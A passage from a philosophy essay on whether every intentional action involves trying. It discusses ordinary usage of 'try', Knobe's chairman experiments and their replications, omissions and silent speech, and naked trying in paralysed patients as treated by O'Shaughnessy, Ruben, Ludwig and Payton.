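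Another possibility is that "try" is ambiguous. McGinn, in *Trying*, quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, "to make an attempt or effort to do something", and a person can make an attempt without making much of an effort. It makes sense to say of a lazy tennis player, "He was trying to win, but he wasn't really trying", which would be a contradiction if "trying" meant the same thing both times.

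The second "trying" in that sentence has no infinitive after it, and neither does "try" in the boast, the order or the exam question. Adding one tends to remove the idea of effort. "I can beat him without even trying to beat him" sounds like a claim about winning by accident. So "try" may imply effort mainly when it has no infinitive, while the dispute about Mary concerns "try" with one. But "You're not even trying to understand" has an infinitive and can still be a complaint about lack of effort.

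Holguín and Lederman are most attracted to the hypothesis of pure trying. On this hypothesis, the standard for trying varies with the conversation, as the standard for "tall" varies between jockeys and basketball players, but "try" also has a minimal reading, on which someone tries if they meet at least one of these standards. The tennis player is purely trying to win, even though he isn't trying in the sense he meant when he boasted.

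Anyone could stipulate that a person "purely tries" whenever she tries on at least one reading of "try". Schroeder's comparison gives some reason to doubt that people ever use "try" itself this way. An event can be unexpected for one person and not for another, but we don't have a weak sense of "unexpected" that covers any event that would surprise anybody at all. On the other hand, the electrician's warning seems to use "try" in a very undemanding sense, and so does the remark that a healthy person would succeed if she tried to raise her arm.

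The minimal reading may also be weaker than some defenders of the ubiquity thesis would like. On that reading, the woman who bought her tickets to Nepal and then had to cancel did try to climb Everest. It is easier to believe that people always try in this weak sense. But O'Shaughnessy thought of trying as the point where mind and body meet, and buying a ticket seems too far removed from climbing to count as trying to climb in that sense.

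### What speakers do in an experiment

Most of this evidence comes from philosophers consulting their own sense of English, but some comes from experiments by linguists studying words like "some". In *Scales and scalarity*, Van Tiel, Pankratz and Sun showed online participants a sentence followed by a picture and asked whether the sentence was a good description of the picture. When the picture showed that a man had succeeded in tying his tie, 44% of answers were that "He tried to tie his tie" was a good description. The figure was 38% for "Some of the socks are pink" when all of the socks were pink, and 60% for a similar sentence with "most". The analysis included 49 people.

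We can't conclude that 56% of answers supported Wittgenstein. He and his followers accept that a person can try and succeed, and the picture didn't show whether the man had had difficulty tying the tie, which many people find fiddly. Participants also had to judge whether the sentence was a good description, and a true sentence can be a poor description. The result does show that, as Grice would expect, speakers often reject "he tried" when they can see that he succeeded, roughly as they reject "some" when they can see that "all" would be right.

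But "try" didn't behave like "some" in every way. People who accepted "some" also tended to accept "most", with a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between "some" and "try" was only 0.15. In a second experiment, van Tiel and colleagues made participants memorise a pattern of squares while they judged the sentences. This changed their answers for "some" and "most" but had no detectable effect on "try". In a third, they trained people to use each word in one particular way. People trained to take "try" as excluding success responded more slowly than those trained to take it literally. The same was true of "some", but the difference for "try" was only marginally significant. So people may not infer failure from "try" in quite the same way as they infer "not all" from "some".

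A study that showed people only successful actions and varied their difficulty would be more useful for the dispute about Mary. If the doubt-or-difficulty condition is part of the meaning of "try", people should dislike "she tried" for the easy actions, but they should also be willing to say "she didn't try" and think that warnings like the electrician's don't apply.

### Does it matter which use is right?

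Ludwig sees "nothing of interest" for action theory in whether ordinary speech follows the use of "try" that requires doubt or difficulty or the one that doesn't. This view has considerable merit. Mary did much the same thing on the evening the bulb was dead as on the evening it worked. Whether the two evenings have something important in common is a question about Mary, and if English had no word for what they share, philosophers could invent one.

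Holguín and Lederman think the undemanding use matters because it bears on an important question about the minimal conditions for exercising agency. They describe pure trying as "a place where agency gets its start". Ludwig could agree that the question is important but deny that we should answer it by studying the word "try". If "she tried" is only a short way of saying that she did something with a certain intention, we would do better to study doing and intending.

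A more serious problem with setting usage aside is that philosophers who draw conclusions about agency from the ubiquity thesis usually argue for it from what people ordinarily say about trying. The onlooker argument, for example, depends on Tom's remark being true in the sense he meant. If a philosopher instead stipulates that "try" applies to everything people do on purpose, the thesis is true by definition, but he can't infer from it that there was an act of will in Mary when she flicked the switch, or that her action was an event of trying. A decision about how to use a word is no evidence of either. He can draw such conclusions only if the thesis is true in a sense he didn't choose for the purpose, so he has to care how people use "try".

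## Does someone who does a thing intentionally always try to do that very thing?

When Mary reached for the switch, she meant to turn on the light. But people also do many things they never set out to do or barely notice doing, such as causing side effects they foresee, taking each step of a walk, leaving letters unanswered and talking to themselves in their heads. In nearly all these cases we can find something the person was trying to do, so the general form of the ubiquity thesis is safe. It is less clear that they were trying to do the very thing they did, as the matching form requires.

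### The chairman and the environment

The best-known evidence against the matching form comes from an experiment in Knobe (2003), *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*. Knobe randomly assigned 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president of a company proposes a programme that will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment, only about profit, and tells the vice-president to go ahead. The programme harms the environment. The second story is the same, except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read the first story, 82% said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, while 77% of those who read the second said he did not intentionally help it.

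Knobe got much the same result from 42 people who read about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill without caring what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70% said he did not move them out intentionally.

Most of the later debate is about why the moral difference matters so much. For the matching form, the harm story is enough:

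1. The chairman harmed the environment intentionally.
2. He was not trying to harm the environment.
3. So a person can do something intentionally without trying to do it.

The chairman was trying to make money, so the general form is unaffected. Knobe had earlier defended something like the matching form. In 1997 he and the psychologist Bertram Malle concluded that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was specifically trying to bring it about. After the chairman experiment, he withdrew that conclusion as too hasty.

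Later studies have mostly confirmed that people accept premise 1. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 published experiments, giving each to about half of 125 samples, which included 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories in total. According to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online record of replications, the difference between the harm and help stories was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) used a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found that 90.5% called the harm intentional, while only 7.5% called the help intentional. The gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants, though still large. The one clear exception is *Examining the replicability of the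 knobe effect*, in which Rasouli Manesh gave sixteen different stories to 416 Iranian students and did not find the asymmetry in any of them. Since both the stories and the population were different, it is hard to know which was responsible.

Premise 2 has less direct support. Knobe asked people about blame, about "intentionally" and later about "intention", but not about whether the chairman tried to harm the environment. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe treats it as obvious that the chairman "clearly was not trying" to do so. The nearest evidence is an experiment in the same paper, in which two groups read the harm story. In one group, 87% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but in the other, only 29% said that it was his intention to harm it. Only about sixteen people answered each question, so the percentages are rough, but the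 gap is very large.

If Ludwig is right that anyone who tries to do something intends to do it, then most of these people should also deny that the chairman was trying. Philosophers who separate trying from intending, as Michael Bratman did with an example about a video game, cannot draw that inference.

A better reason to accept premise 2 is that trying can fail. If the programme makes the expected profit and turns out to be harmless, the chairman hasn't failed at anything, and he has no reason to look for another way of harming the environment. Mary, by contrast, had failed to do something when she flicked the switch and the bulb was dead, and she had a reason to try again.

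An article in Scientific American explains why people say that the chairman didn't help the environment intentionally: he was "not at all trying" to help it. This inference from the matching form sounds very natural. But he wasn't trying to harm the environment in the other story either, so the same inference would show that he didn't harm it intentionally. Anyone who accepts premise 2 must therefore either deny that the harm was intentional or give up the matching form as it stands.

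### Was the harm really intentional?

The philosophers Adams and Steadman suggested that people call the harm intentional because "he didn't do it intentionally" would imply that he was not to blame. This is Grice's idea again, and philosophers who used it to defend "Mary tried" may hope to use it here. But here it would have to explain why more than four people in five agree to something false, not just why people avoid saying something true, as in Mary's case.

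Knobe tested the suggestion by avoiding the word "intentionally". We normally say that someone did a thing "in order to" achieve something only if he did it on purpose. If a man trips on his way to the fridge, we don't say that he tripped in order to get a beer. Knobe asked 77 people how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed (or helped) the environment in order to increase profits, on a scale from −3 for "sounds wrong" to +3 for "sounds right". The average was +0.6 for "harmed" and −1 for "helped". People could have rejected the "harmed" sentence without seeming to excuse the chairman, but on the whole they didn't reject it. Since +0.6 is only slightly above the midpoint, this supports premise 1 only modestly.

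Perhaps people think that the chairman secretly wanted the harm. In that case he may have been trying to cause it, and premise 2 would be false. Cova's *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument* describes an experiment in which Guglielmo and Malle used a new help story, where the chairman is delighted to help the environment. Participants rated his desire to help about as high as his desire to harm in the original story. Yet 56% said that he helped intentionally, against 87% who said that he harmed intentionally. So the desires that people attribute to him can't fully explain why they judge helping and harming differently.

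Philosophers need not follow the majority, and Knobe agrees that ordinary language doesn't settle the question. Alfred Mele once held that nobody ever brings about a side effect intentionally, though he withdrew this after seeing Knobe's results. If we use "intentionally" that way, the chairman is not a counterexample to the matching form, but only because we have chosen a use that excludes him. It seems better to keep the ordinary use and restrict the thesis to things that people do as ends or as means to ends. The harm was neither an end nor a means, since the chairman didn't want it and it did nothing to bring in the profits. Lawyers make a similar distinction between direct and oblique intention.

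### Steps and keystrokes

Suppose Mary's walk home from the station takes two thousand steps. If the ubiquity thesis is right, she is trying to get home, but it is harder to believe that she tries to take the nine-hundredth step, which she doesn't notice. The same is true of a fast typist typing the "h" in "the".

These are counterexamples only if Mary takes the step intentionally and the typist presses the key intentionally. That doesn't follow from their larger intentions. Ludwig points out that someone can intend to paint a room blue without also intending to paint it some colour, although she can't paint it blue without painting it some colour. Mary might likewise intend to walk home without intending to take any particular step.

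But denying that the keystroke was intentional is a weak reply. "She pressed H in order to type 'the'" sounds fine, so by Knobe's test she pressed it intentionally. The better reply is that she was trying to press it. Suppose the H key is broken, and a colleague who knows this sees her start typing. He can correctly say "she'll try to type an H and nothing will appear", even if she is thinking only about what to write. When the key works, she does her own part in exactly the same way, so she is trying then too. This is the same argument as the one about the dead bulb, and it doesn't depend on how much attention she pays. It also applies to Mary's steps, since if her foot slid on ice we could say that she was trying to take a step.

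Attention would matter if trying were a kind of concentration. In *Are you trying?*, Montero argues that we shouldn't generalise from everyday tasks to expert performance, because experts have trained for years and can think about their actions as they perform them. A concert pianist may well be trying, in some fuller sense, to play each note. But a broken key would stop the inattentive typist just as it would stop the pianist, and both would have been trying to press it in the undemanding sense of "try".

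At a lower level, people do things that aren't intentional at all. A person who makes a fist contracts muscles in her forearm, but as Ludwig notes, she may have no idea how this works. We wouldn't normally say that she was trying to contract those muscles, or that she contracted them intentionally. So the lowest level at which people try to do things seems to be about the same as the lowest level at which they do things intentionally, as the matching form predicts.

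On a deflationary account, two thousand tries in one walk means only that two thousand unremarkable sentences about Mary are true. The large number would be a good objection if every try were a felt effort or a separate act of will.

### Keeping still and leaving things undone

People often try not to do things. Ludwig's examples include trying not to fidget, cough or smile, but in such cases the person usually has to resist an urge. Suppose instead that a radiographer asks Mary to keep still for two seconds, and she does so easily. Someone who wrongly believes that the table is about to jolt could say "she'll at least try to keep still", and his remark seems true. Mary is also doing something, since she is holding a position and would correct it if she began to drift. Keeping still on purpose therefore looks like any other easy action.

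McGinn argues that nobody can try to do what she believes she can't avoid doing, and that there could therefore be actions without trying. If the radiographer has strapped Mary down so tightly that Mary is certain she can't move, perhaps she is no longer trying to keep still. But it is also doubtful that she is keeping still intentionally, rather than just lying there and not minding. The same doubt applies to McGinn's own examples, such as an eyelid that closes by reflex.

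Omissions are a more serious problem. Tom has quarrelled with his brother and deliberately doesn't phone him on his birthday. He spends the day in the garden and never feels any urge to call. He may be trying to punish his brother, which is enough for the general claim that every intentional action involves trying to do something. It is less clear that he was trying not to phone him.

Saying that Tom tried not to phone his brother makes it sound as if he kept reaching for the phone and stopping himself. In Mary's case, we could explain this sort of suggestion as conversational implicature, because an onlooker's remark about her seemed true. An onlooker's remark gives less support for that explanation in Tom's case. Suppose his wife knows that his phone sometimes calls people from inside his pocket. If she said, "He'll try not to phone his brother, but the phone will do it anyway," that would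 sound wrong unless Tom was taking some precaution. It would be more natural to say that he doesn't mean to phone him.

On Ludwig's account, which he says covers negative actions, "Tom tried not to phone" is true if Tom did something with the intention of not phoning. Switching off the phone would count, but gardening wouldn't, unless he went into the garden to keep away from the phone. So it looks as if Tom intentionally didn't phone but wasn't trying not to. The best reply is that the ubiquity thesis is about what people do, and not phoning is leaving something undone. This is reasonable, but it restricts the thesis a second time, and it requires us to distinguish Mary, who does something to keep still, from Tom, who doesn't have to do anything.

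### Talking to oneself and thinking of giraffes

O'Shaughnessy himself made an exception for talking to oneself. According to *Mental Actions*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the 2009 book in which he argued for this exception, he contrasted such acts with remembering. If someone tries to remember a name and succeeds, her trying causes the remembering. But if she talks to herself silently, or imagines raising her arm, her willing and her acting are the same thing, so in his view these acts involve the will but no trying.

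Gregory (2021) goes further and argues that silent utterances aren't actions. Frankfort (2022), in *Action and Reaction*, reports one of Gregory's reasons: we never experience failing to say something to ourselves, and Gregory thinks the best explanation is that we never try. In the main example, a walker notices green leaves and the words "Spring's starting" come into her head. The example is convincing, but it isn't a counterexample to the matching form, since she doesn't produce the words intentionally. Gregory accepts that a person can also decide to say "Grass is green" silently and then do so, and that this is an action. Frankfort thinks there are many more such actions, including the questions a diner silently asks himself while choosing from a menu.

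People sometimes fail at deliberate silent speech. Someone can try to recite a poem in her head and get stuck in the third verse. With a single word, it is hard to see how she could fail unless something interrupted her. The onlooker argument doesn't show that people try in cases like this, but they could be trying even if they never fail. Holguín and Lederman call a thing "agentially perfect" if whoever tries to do it does it, and whoever does it tries to. They argue that trying is agentially perfect. If so, people can try to do at least one thing that they can't fail to do, and saying a word silently may be another. O'Shaughnessy's exception then depends on his assumption that trying must produce something distinct from itself, which a deflationary account rejects.

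Mele raises a different difficulty by distinguishing trying to do something from trying to bring it about that one does it. Frankfort illustrates the distinction with falling asleep. Strictly speaking, trying to fall asleep isn't an action, because falling asleep is something that happens to a person. But she can try to bring it about that she falls asleep, perhaps by counting sheep or taking a pill. Mele thinks that, in the same strict sense, nobody can try to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g". Mary can concentrate on the task and keep count, but she has to wait for "giraffe" to occur to her. If she comes up with seven names, she may have intentionally done something that she couldn't try to do.

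Mary's case is a counterexample only if we are strict about "try" and relaxed about "intentionally". Strictly, what she did intentionally was bring it about that she thought of seven animals, and she was trying to do that. If we relax and say that she intentionally thought of seven animals, we can also say, as most people would, that she was trying to think of seven animals. Ludwig defends the relaxed usage. When the verb after "try to" isn't an action verb, he takes the phrase to be short for trying to do something to bring the result about. Mary's thinking of a giraffe isn't a counterexample either. She couldn't have set out to think of a giraffe in particular without already thinking of one, so she neither tried to do it nor did it intentionally.

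McGinn's list of things people can and can't try to do fits this reply. They can try to calculate, remember or imagine something. They can't simply try to believe something, to want it or to feel angry, though they can do things that will lead to these states. The things they can't simply try to do are also things they can't simply do intentionally.

### The restricted version

The matching form survives these cases if we limit it to things done as an end or as a means to an end. Someone who intentionally does such a thing is trying to do it, in the undemanding sense of "try". This version excludes harming the environment, which was neither an end nor a means. Tom's not phoning was a means to punishing his brother, so this version excludes it only if we insist that it wasn't something Tom did. The version is least secure for simple mental acts, such as saying one word silently.

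Ludwig should find the restricted version almost trivial, since a person who does something as an end or a means ordinarily does it with the intention of doing it. Wittgenstein's followers would still reject it, because Mary turned on the light as a means to lighting the hall and had no doubt or difficulty. The restricted version also supports fewer conclusions about people's aims than the original. If the original were true, a court that found the chairman had intentionally harmed the environment could conclude that he was trying to harm it. On the restricted version, the court would first have to find out whether the harm was part of his plan.

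## When someone tries and nothing moves, what has taken place?

In most cases where someone tries and fails, they still do something with their body. When Mary failed to turn on the light because the bulb was dead, she still flicked the switch. If the switch had jammed, she would still have pressed on it with her finger. We might identify her trying to turn on the light with what she did in each case. But if she tried and failed to move even her finger, her trying can't have been something she did with her body, because she did nothing with it.

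Philosophers call trying that results in no action "naked trying". Examples of it have persuaded many of them that there are events of trying, since there seems to be nothing else in these cases for "she tried" to describe.

### Two patients without feeling

The best-known examples come from William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), who took them from the reports of two doctors. Adolf Strümpell described a boy who had no feeling except through his right eye and left ear. When someone held the boy's hand fixed, he "thought constantly that he opened and shut his hand". Octave Landry had a patient who, with his eyes closed, couldn't tell how far he had moved a limb, or even whether it had moved. If Landry prevented a movement the patient meant to make, the patient didn't notice and supposed the limb had gone where he intended.

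Philosophers usually tell a neater story about Landry's patient. In Steward's version, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the doctor blindfolds the patient and asks him to raise his arm at a signal, but then holds the arm down. When the blindfold comes off, the patient is surprised that his arm hasn't gone up. The argument is that he must have tried to raise it, because that explains why he thought it was up.

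The passage from Landry that James quotes doesn't mention surprise, which fits Strümpell's boy better. Strümpell and his colleagues would blindfold him, carry him around the room and lay him on a table in strange positions, and he was astonished when they uncovered his eyes. But he hadn't been trying to do anything. He had just been wrong about where his limbs were, so surprise alone is poor evidence of trying. It matters more that Landry's patient thought he had moved his limb himself, and James's text does support this.

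Neither patient was paralysed. Landry's patient could touch his thumb to each finger when he watched his hand, and James cited both cases to show that people need sensations to guide a series of movements. The "paralysis" in Landry's 1855 dissertation was of the *sensation* of muscular activity, as Walusinski (2013) explains in *Pioneering the Concepts of Stereognosis and Polyradiculoneuritis*. So when Landry held the limb, the patient's muscles presumably contracted and the limb pressed against Landry's hand. Ludwig allows that a person in this position may be pushing against the resistance without knowing it. If he is, he has done something, so his trying wasn't naked.

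### Full paralysis

In a clear case of naked trying, the muscles don't contract. Ludwig imagines that somebody has secretly injected him with succinylcholine, which stops nerve impulses from reaching the muscles. He decides to raise his arm and sets about it, but nothing moves.

Something similar could happen in an ordinary hospital. Suppose Mary is waiting for an operation on her hand, and an injection near her shoulder has numbed and paralysed her whole arm, which is hidden from her by a cloth. The surgeon asks her to raise her hand. She thinks she has done so and asks whether it is up. When the surgeon says no, Mary says that she tried.

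Ruben, in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying*, argues that people like Mary really have tried, because otherwise they would not be surprised. Merely intending to raise her hand would not explain Mary's surprise, since people often intend to do something immediately and then, from weakness or inertia, don't do it. A man who intends to get out of bed this minute isn't surprised to find himself still there. Mary is surprised, so she must have done more than intend to raise her hand.

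Perhaps she only believes that she tried, which would explain her surprise just as well. Ruben rules this out by holding that anyone who believes she has tried to do something has tried to do it. He doesn't defend this principle at length, but he thinks anyone who rejects it has to explain why an otherwise rational person would make such a mistake.

The principle is too strong. Someone may wrongly believe that she tried to ring the bank last week because she remembers meaning to. Ruben could restrict it to what a person is trying to do now, but Ludwig gives an example that casts doubt even on that version. A man once saw somebody flap his arms in front of a door, and the door happened to open. Now he stands in front of the same door and flaps his own arms, with no further plan. He thinks he is trying to open the door, but an onlooker may doubt that flapping his arms counts as trying, and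 Ludwig leaves the question open.

Mary's case is easier, because she has no strange theory about how hands go up. She responded to the surgeon as she would have on any other day. We would very naturally say that she tried, and most philosophers on both sides of the dispute about tryings agree that she did.

### O'Shaughnessy's argument for events

In 1973, O'Shaughnessy used Landry's patient to argue that tryings are events. Steward's review quotes the central passage, and the argument applies equally to Mary.

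1. Mary tried to raise her hand when the surgeon asked her to, so her remark "I tried" was true.
2. Something in the world at that time made it true.
3. Her trying had causes, such as her decision to do as the surgeon asked, and effects, such as signals travelling down her nerves.
4. Anything that has a particular time and place, and has causes and effects, is an event.
5. So her trying was an event.

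If an event like this took place when Mary's arm was paralysed, one presumably also takes place when her arm is healthy, and in that case it leads to her arm's going up. If the ubiquity thesis is also true, such an event occurs whenever anyone acts. Some philosophers also claim that this event is the action itself, or that all actions occur inside the body, but both claims need further argument.

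We can accept step 2 without accepting that an event of trying made Mary's remark true. Where Mary was at six and when she was due can make "Mary was late at six o'clock" true, but nobody concludes from this that there was an event of being late.

Step 3 seems to deal with this, since it says that Mary's trying had causes and effects. But the facts behind it are that Mary tried because the surgeon asked her to, and that signals went down her nerves because she tried. "Because" doesn't always connect two events. A plant may die because nobody watered it, but nobody's watering it isn't an event. Some event in Mary's brain surely caused the signals, but we still need a reason to say that this event was her trying, rather than something that happened in her when she tried. Steward mentions the second possibility, that neural activity somehow grounds the fact that a person tried without being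 identical with her trying.

### Did Mary perform an action in her brain?

Some philosophers question whether anyone ever tries without acting. In *Trying and the Arguments from Total Failure* (2008), Thor Grünbaum questions how well we understand the examples of such "naked trying", though he doesn't claim it is impossible. He hopes to weaken the motivation for theories of action that rest on these examples. His worry is reasonable. Normally Mary just raises her hand, so when someone asks what she did under the cloth, it doesn't help to answer that she did what she always does to raise it.

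Ruben thinks that Grünbaum confuses trying with a feeling of effort. James denied that people feel the signals from the brain to the muscles, but he still wrote of a paralysed person that "the volition occurs" while the hand stays still. Some patients also distinguish trying from feeling effort. Ruben quotes one from a 1982 study of paralysis who couldn't move the fingers of one hand and knew what movement to try for, but "could not feel any effort in it at all". Defenders of the ubiquity thesis need this distinction, because nobody has a feeling of trying when flicking an ordinary switch. But it makes Ruben's principle harder to explain, because if trying doesn't feel like anything, it is unclear how Mary knows that she tried, let alone why she couldn't be wrong about it.

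George Wilson and Cleveland accept that a paralysed person can try, but deny that the trying is naked. They think that trying to do something always consists in performing some action with that aim, and that in a case like Mary's the action is brain activity. On Cleveland's account, the agent performs a range of brain activity and intends that very activity to result in his arm moving.

The words "of that activity" matter because they distinguish a specific intention from a general one. While she waited, Mary may have had a general intention to raise her hand whenever the surgeon asked, which any of countless hand-raisings would have fulfilled. Someone pushing at a stuck door has a more specific intention, because he means this very push to open the door. Philosophers call this a de re intention, from the Latin for "about the thing". Wilson and Cleveland hold that Mary had such an intention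 about what was going on in her brain. She didn't need to know that it was brain activity. Wilson says that a paralysed person may be aware only that he is doing something or other to get his arm up.

Cleveland argues against O'Shaughnessy's use of paralysis to find an act of will in every action. He thinks Mary's brain activity was an action because she did it for a purpose, which is also what makes pushing a door an action. When her arm is healthy, she moves it for that purpose, and there is no need to look for an act of will behind the movement. The action in the paralysis case is unusual, so we shouldn't model ordinary actions on it.

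Ruben objects, first, that we have no grounds for attributing this intention to Mary. She intended to raise her hand, and perhaps nothing more. His second and more serious objection is that brain activity isn't something people perform. Wilson had suggested that this is only a question about how to use the word "perform", since such processes are part of a person's normal control over her body. Ruben answers that what a person controls is different from what has to happen for her to control anything. Mary couldn't raise her hand unless her heart was beating, but her heartbeat isn't one of her actions.

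Ruben then offers Wilson and Cleveland a better defence. We often count the effects of what people do among the things they have done. The man at the switch alerted the prowler without knowing it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch the description of an action to include more of its effects. Perhaps we can also stretch it backwards to include causes. When Mary raises a healthy arm, certain neurones have to fire first, so we might say she fired them, unintentionally, by raising her arm.

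But this doesn't help when Mary is paralysed. The man alerted the prowler only because he did something intentionally, which was to turn on the light. Mary raised nothing, so there was no intentional action to stretch.

Steward replies that this begs the question against O'Shaughnessy, who thought the patient's trying was itself an action. If he was right, there was something intentional to stretch after all. But Wilson and Cleveland can't easily use this reply. They wanted to explain trying as performing some action, and if they used it, the brain activity would count as an action only because it was a case of trying.

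Cleveland's view has another awkward consequence. Much the same activity goes on in Mary's brain whether or not she has had the injection. On this view, that activity is her action if her arm is paralysed, but if her arm is healthy, her action is the movement and the brain activity is only one of its causes. Whether she performed an action in her brain would then depend on the state of the nerves in her shoulder.

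Gideon Yaffe, whose book *Attempts* is mainly about criminal law, accepts naked trying without supposing that the brain activity is an action. As Ruben explains the view, a person tries to do something when her intention to do it causes one of the steps that would normally lead to her doing it. That step may be only a nerve releasing acetylcholine, the chemical that activates muscles. Mary's signals stopped at her shoulder, but they got far enough for her to have tried. The man who stayed in bed wasn't trying to get up, because his intention hadn't started anything.

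Yaffe's view seems right about both of them, but it makes trying depend on facts that a person can't detect. If a small stroke had blocked the path at its first step, Mary would have been just as sure that she had tried, and just as surprised, but on Yaffe's view she would have been wrong.

### Ruben's conditional theory

Ruben agrees with O'Shaughnessy that people like Mary have tried. But O'Shaughnessy counted the trying as an action, whereas Ruben thinks Mary performed no action and there was no such event as her trying. On his theory, "Mary tried to raise her hand" means roughly that she would have raised it intentionally if certain conditions had held. Ludwig summarises the conditions as being that she has the same desires and other attitudes in favour of raising it, that she has enough skill, and that nothing blocks or prevents her. The injection blocked her. On the same account, she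 counts as having tried to turn on the light when the bulb was dead because she would have turned it on if the bulb had worked.

On Ruben's theory, there are no particular acts or events of trying. As he points out, this means we don't have to say where they are, or whether they cause physical actions or are identical with them. A sugar lump's solubility isn't an event either, and the lump can be soluble without ever going near water, but Ruben doesn't think that trying is a disposition like solubility.

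Whether someone would have moved if unrestrained doesn't settle whether they are trying to move. Suppose a nurse has strapped Mary's arm to the table. Mary's nose itches, and she would raise her hand to scratch it if there were no strap, but she knows about the strap and doesn't bother to try. A stubborn patient, on the other hand, might push his arm upwards only because a doctor is holding it down. He is trying to raise it, but he would have left it on the table if the doctor had let go.

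Removing the obstacle in these examples also changes what the person wants or intends to do. Philosophers call such cases "finking", and Ruben lists them among the objections he answers. Ludwig's summary suggests keeping the person's attitudes the same when we imagine the obstacle gone. Mary didn't intend to raise her hand, so she wouldn't have raised it even without the strap. The stubborn patient was determined to raise his arm, and if he had stayed determined, it would have gone up. This gives the right results, though it is a little odd to imagine him still determined to defy a doctor who isn't holding him.

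Steward has a deeper objection. Suppose doctors are holding down the arms of two patients, Ann and Ben, when the signal sounds. Ann tries to raise her arm, but Ben has dozed off. Ann would have raised her arm if nobody had been holding it, and Ben wouldn't have. The obvious explanation is that Ann had already done her part. Steward argues that if Landry's patient would have raised his arm without the doctor's interference, then everything else required must already have been in place, including his own "active intervention". We might as well call that intervention a trying. In that case Ruben has the explanation backwards, since the conditional is true because the patient tried.

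In a later paper, Ruben replies that many truths have nothing that makes them true. General truths seem to be like this, and conditionals about what would have happened may be too. He adds that dispositions need an underlying basis, but that trying isn't a disposition. But it is hard to believe that nothing about Ann and Ben at the time accounts for the difference between them.

Ruben doesn't have to say this. He accepts that something goes on in the brain of a person who tries, so he can say that it happened in Ann and not in Ben. Steward will then ask why that wasn't Ann's trying. Ruben's best answer may be that different things account for the conditional in different cases, so there needn't be any one kind of event that counts as trying. In the case of the dead bulb, for example, those things include Mary's flicking the switch. This answer keeps the claim that there are no tryings, but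 it makes the theory less interesting, because the conditional is no longer the most basic thing we can say about what happened.

Ruben also has to explain what it means to say that Mary tried at ten past nine if no trying took place then. He suggests four possible explanations, one of which treats trying as a relation between a person and a time. He admits that each comes with "serious metaphysical baggage".

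### Payton's defence of attempts

In 2021 Jonathan Payton defended the existence of attempts by arguing that we can't make sense of what people say about trying without them. His argument extends Davidson's account of adverbs to "try", a step Ruben had already rejected in *Trying in some way* (2013). Payton added new examples, which Ruben describes and answers in a later paper.

One group of examples concerns perception. Suppose that Tom saw Mary try to open her front door, and his wife saw it too. Payton concludes that they both saw an event, Mary's trying. "It" can't refer to Mary, or we would say "her". Seeing Mary while she was trying also isn't the same as seeing her try. If a hedge hid everything but her feet, Tom may have seen her without seeing her try to open the door.

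Ruben answers that they saw an action, such as her turning the key, which she did because she believed it would open the door. The sentence requires an action because "saw" requires something to see. "Mary tried to open the door" does not require an action. This reply is convincing and fits the hospital case. The surgeon might have seen from Mary's frown *that* she was trying, but could hardly have seen her try.

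Payton's main objection concerns adverbs. "Mary noisily tried to open the door" can be true even if she was hoping to open it quietly, so if there was no trying, something else must have been noisy. Ruben says that it may have been Mary, if she was singing at the time, or something she did, such as turning the key. In the second case, the sentence means that she did something noisy which, under the right conditions, would have been, or led to, her opening the door intentionally.

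Ruben's account of "noisily tried" mentions an action, while his account of plain "tried" doesn't. Payton thinks this is incompatible with naked trying. Ruben replies that the adverb introduces the action, since nobody can noisily try to do something without being noisy or doing something noisy. He gives an example from football, where a team wins if it scores more goals than the other side, but winning elegantly isn't the same as scoring more elegant goals than the other side. So when we add an adverb to a sentence, we can't always just add it to the analysis too.

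Adverbs that can apply to naked trying are harder for Ruben to explain. "Mary quickly tried to raise her hand" could be true in the hospital, where no action of hers was quick. Ruben suggests that in such a case only a short time passed between two other events, perhaps the surgeon's request and Mary's coming to believe that her hand was up. But a patient who knows that her arm is paralysed may quickly try to raise it without ever believing that it is up. Payton had objected that the suggestion wouldn't work for every case, and proposed on Ruben's behalf that the relevant belief might instead be the patient's belief that she is trying. Ruben accepts this for some cases and says that the context determines which events matter. That may avoid counterexamples, but Payton explains the sentence more simply by saying that Mary's attempt came soon after the request.

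Payton thinks an attempt is a process that begins in the brain and usually extends to the muscles, the limbs and some of their effects. When Mary was paralysed, the process stopped near its beginning. This view has the considerable attraction of treating successful trying and naked trying, in which nothing moves, as the same kind of thing.

Payton is willing to stay neutral on whether Mary performed an action, but suggests that her brain activity might count as one because the right sorts of mental states caused it. This suggestion draws on the causal theory of action, which says that a person raises her arm if suitable beliefs and desires cause the arm to rise in the right way. Ruben replies that the theory needs a pair such as raising and rising, where mental states cause the second and there is thereby an action of the first kind. "Try" has no such partner, because nothing is related to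 Mary's trying as her arm's rising is related to her raising it. So the theory doesn't explain how activity in her brain could be an action, and Payton may do better to stay neutral. Ruben finds neutrality puzzling too, because "try" seems to mean the same thing whether or not the person's body moves, so he doesn't see how only some tryings could be actions.

Ruben ends by arguing that if both theories can account for what we say, we should prefer the simpler one, which doesn't add attempts to the things that exist. This argument is weaker than it may seem, because Ruben already accepts that there was activity in Mary's brain, and saying that this activity was her attempt gives it a second name without adding another event. Ruben does avoid having to say exactly which brain activity was the attempt.

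### Ludwig's schema

Ludwig also denies that there are tryings, but he doesn't explain trying by what would have happened. He thinks "I tried to open the door" abbreviates a schema, "I ψ-ed with the intention of opening the door", where ψ stands for a verb the speaker hasn't supplied, such as "turned the handle" or "pushed".

"Something" is often a placeholder in this way. If Tom says there is something that he and his wife both believe, we expect him to say what they believe, not to show us an object. If we ask what Mary did, we expect an answer like "she turned the handle". On Ludwig's account, asking what tryings are is like asking what doing-somethings are, which isn't a sensible question.

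Ludwig supports this with some grammatical evidence, drawing on Ruben. He compares the grammar of "his opening of the door", which describes an event, with that of "his trying to open the door".

| Change | "Opening of" | "Trying to" |
|---|---|---|
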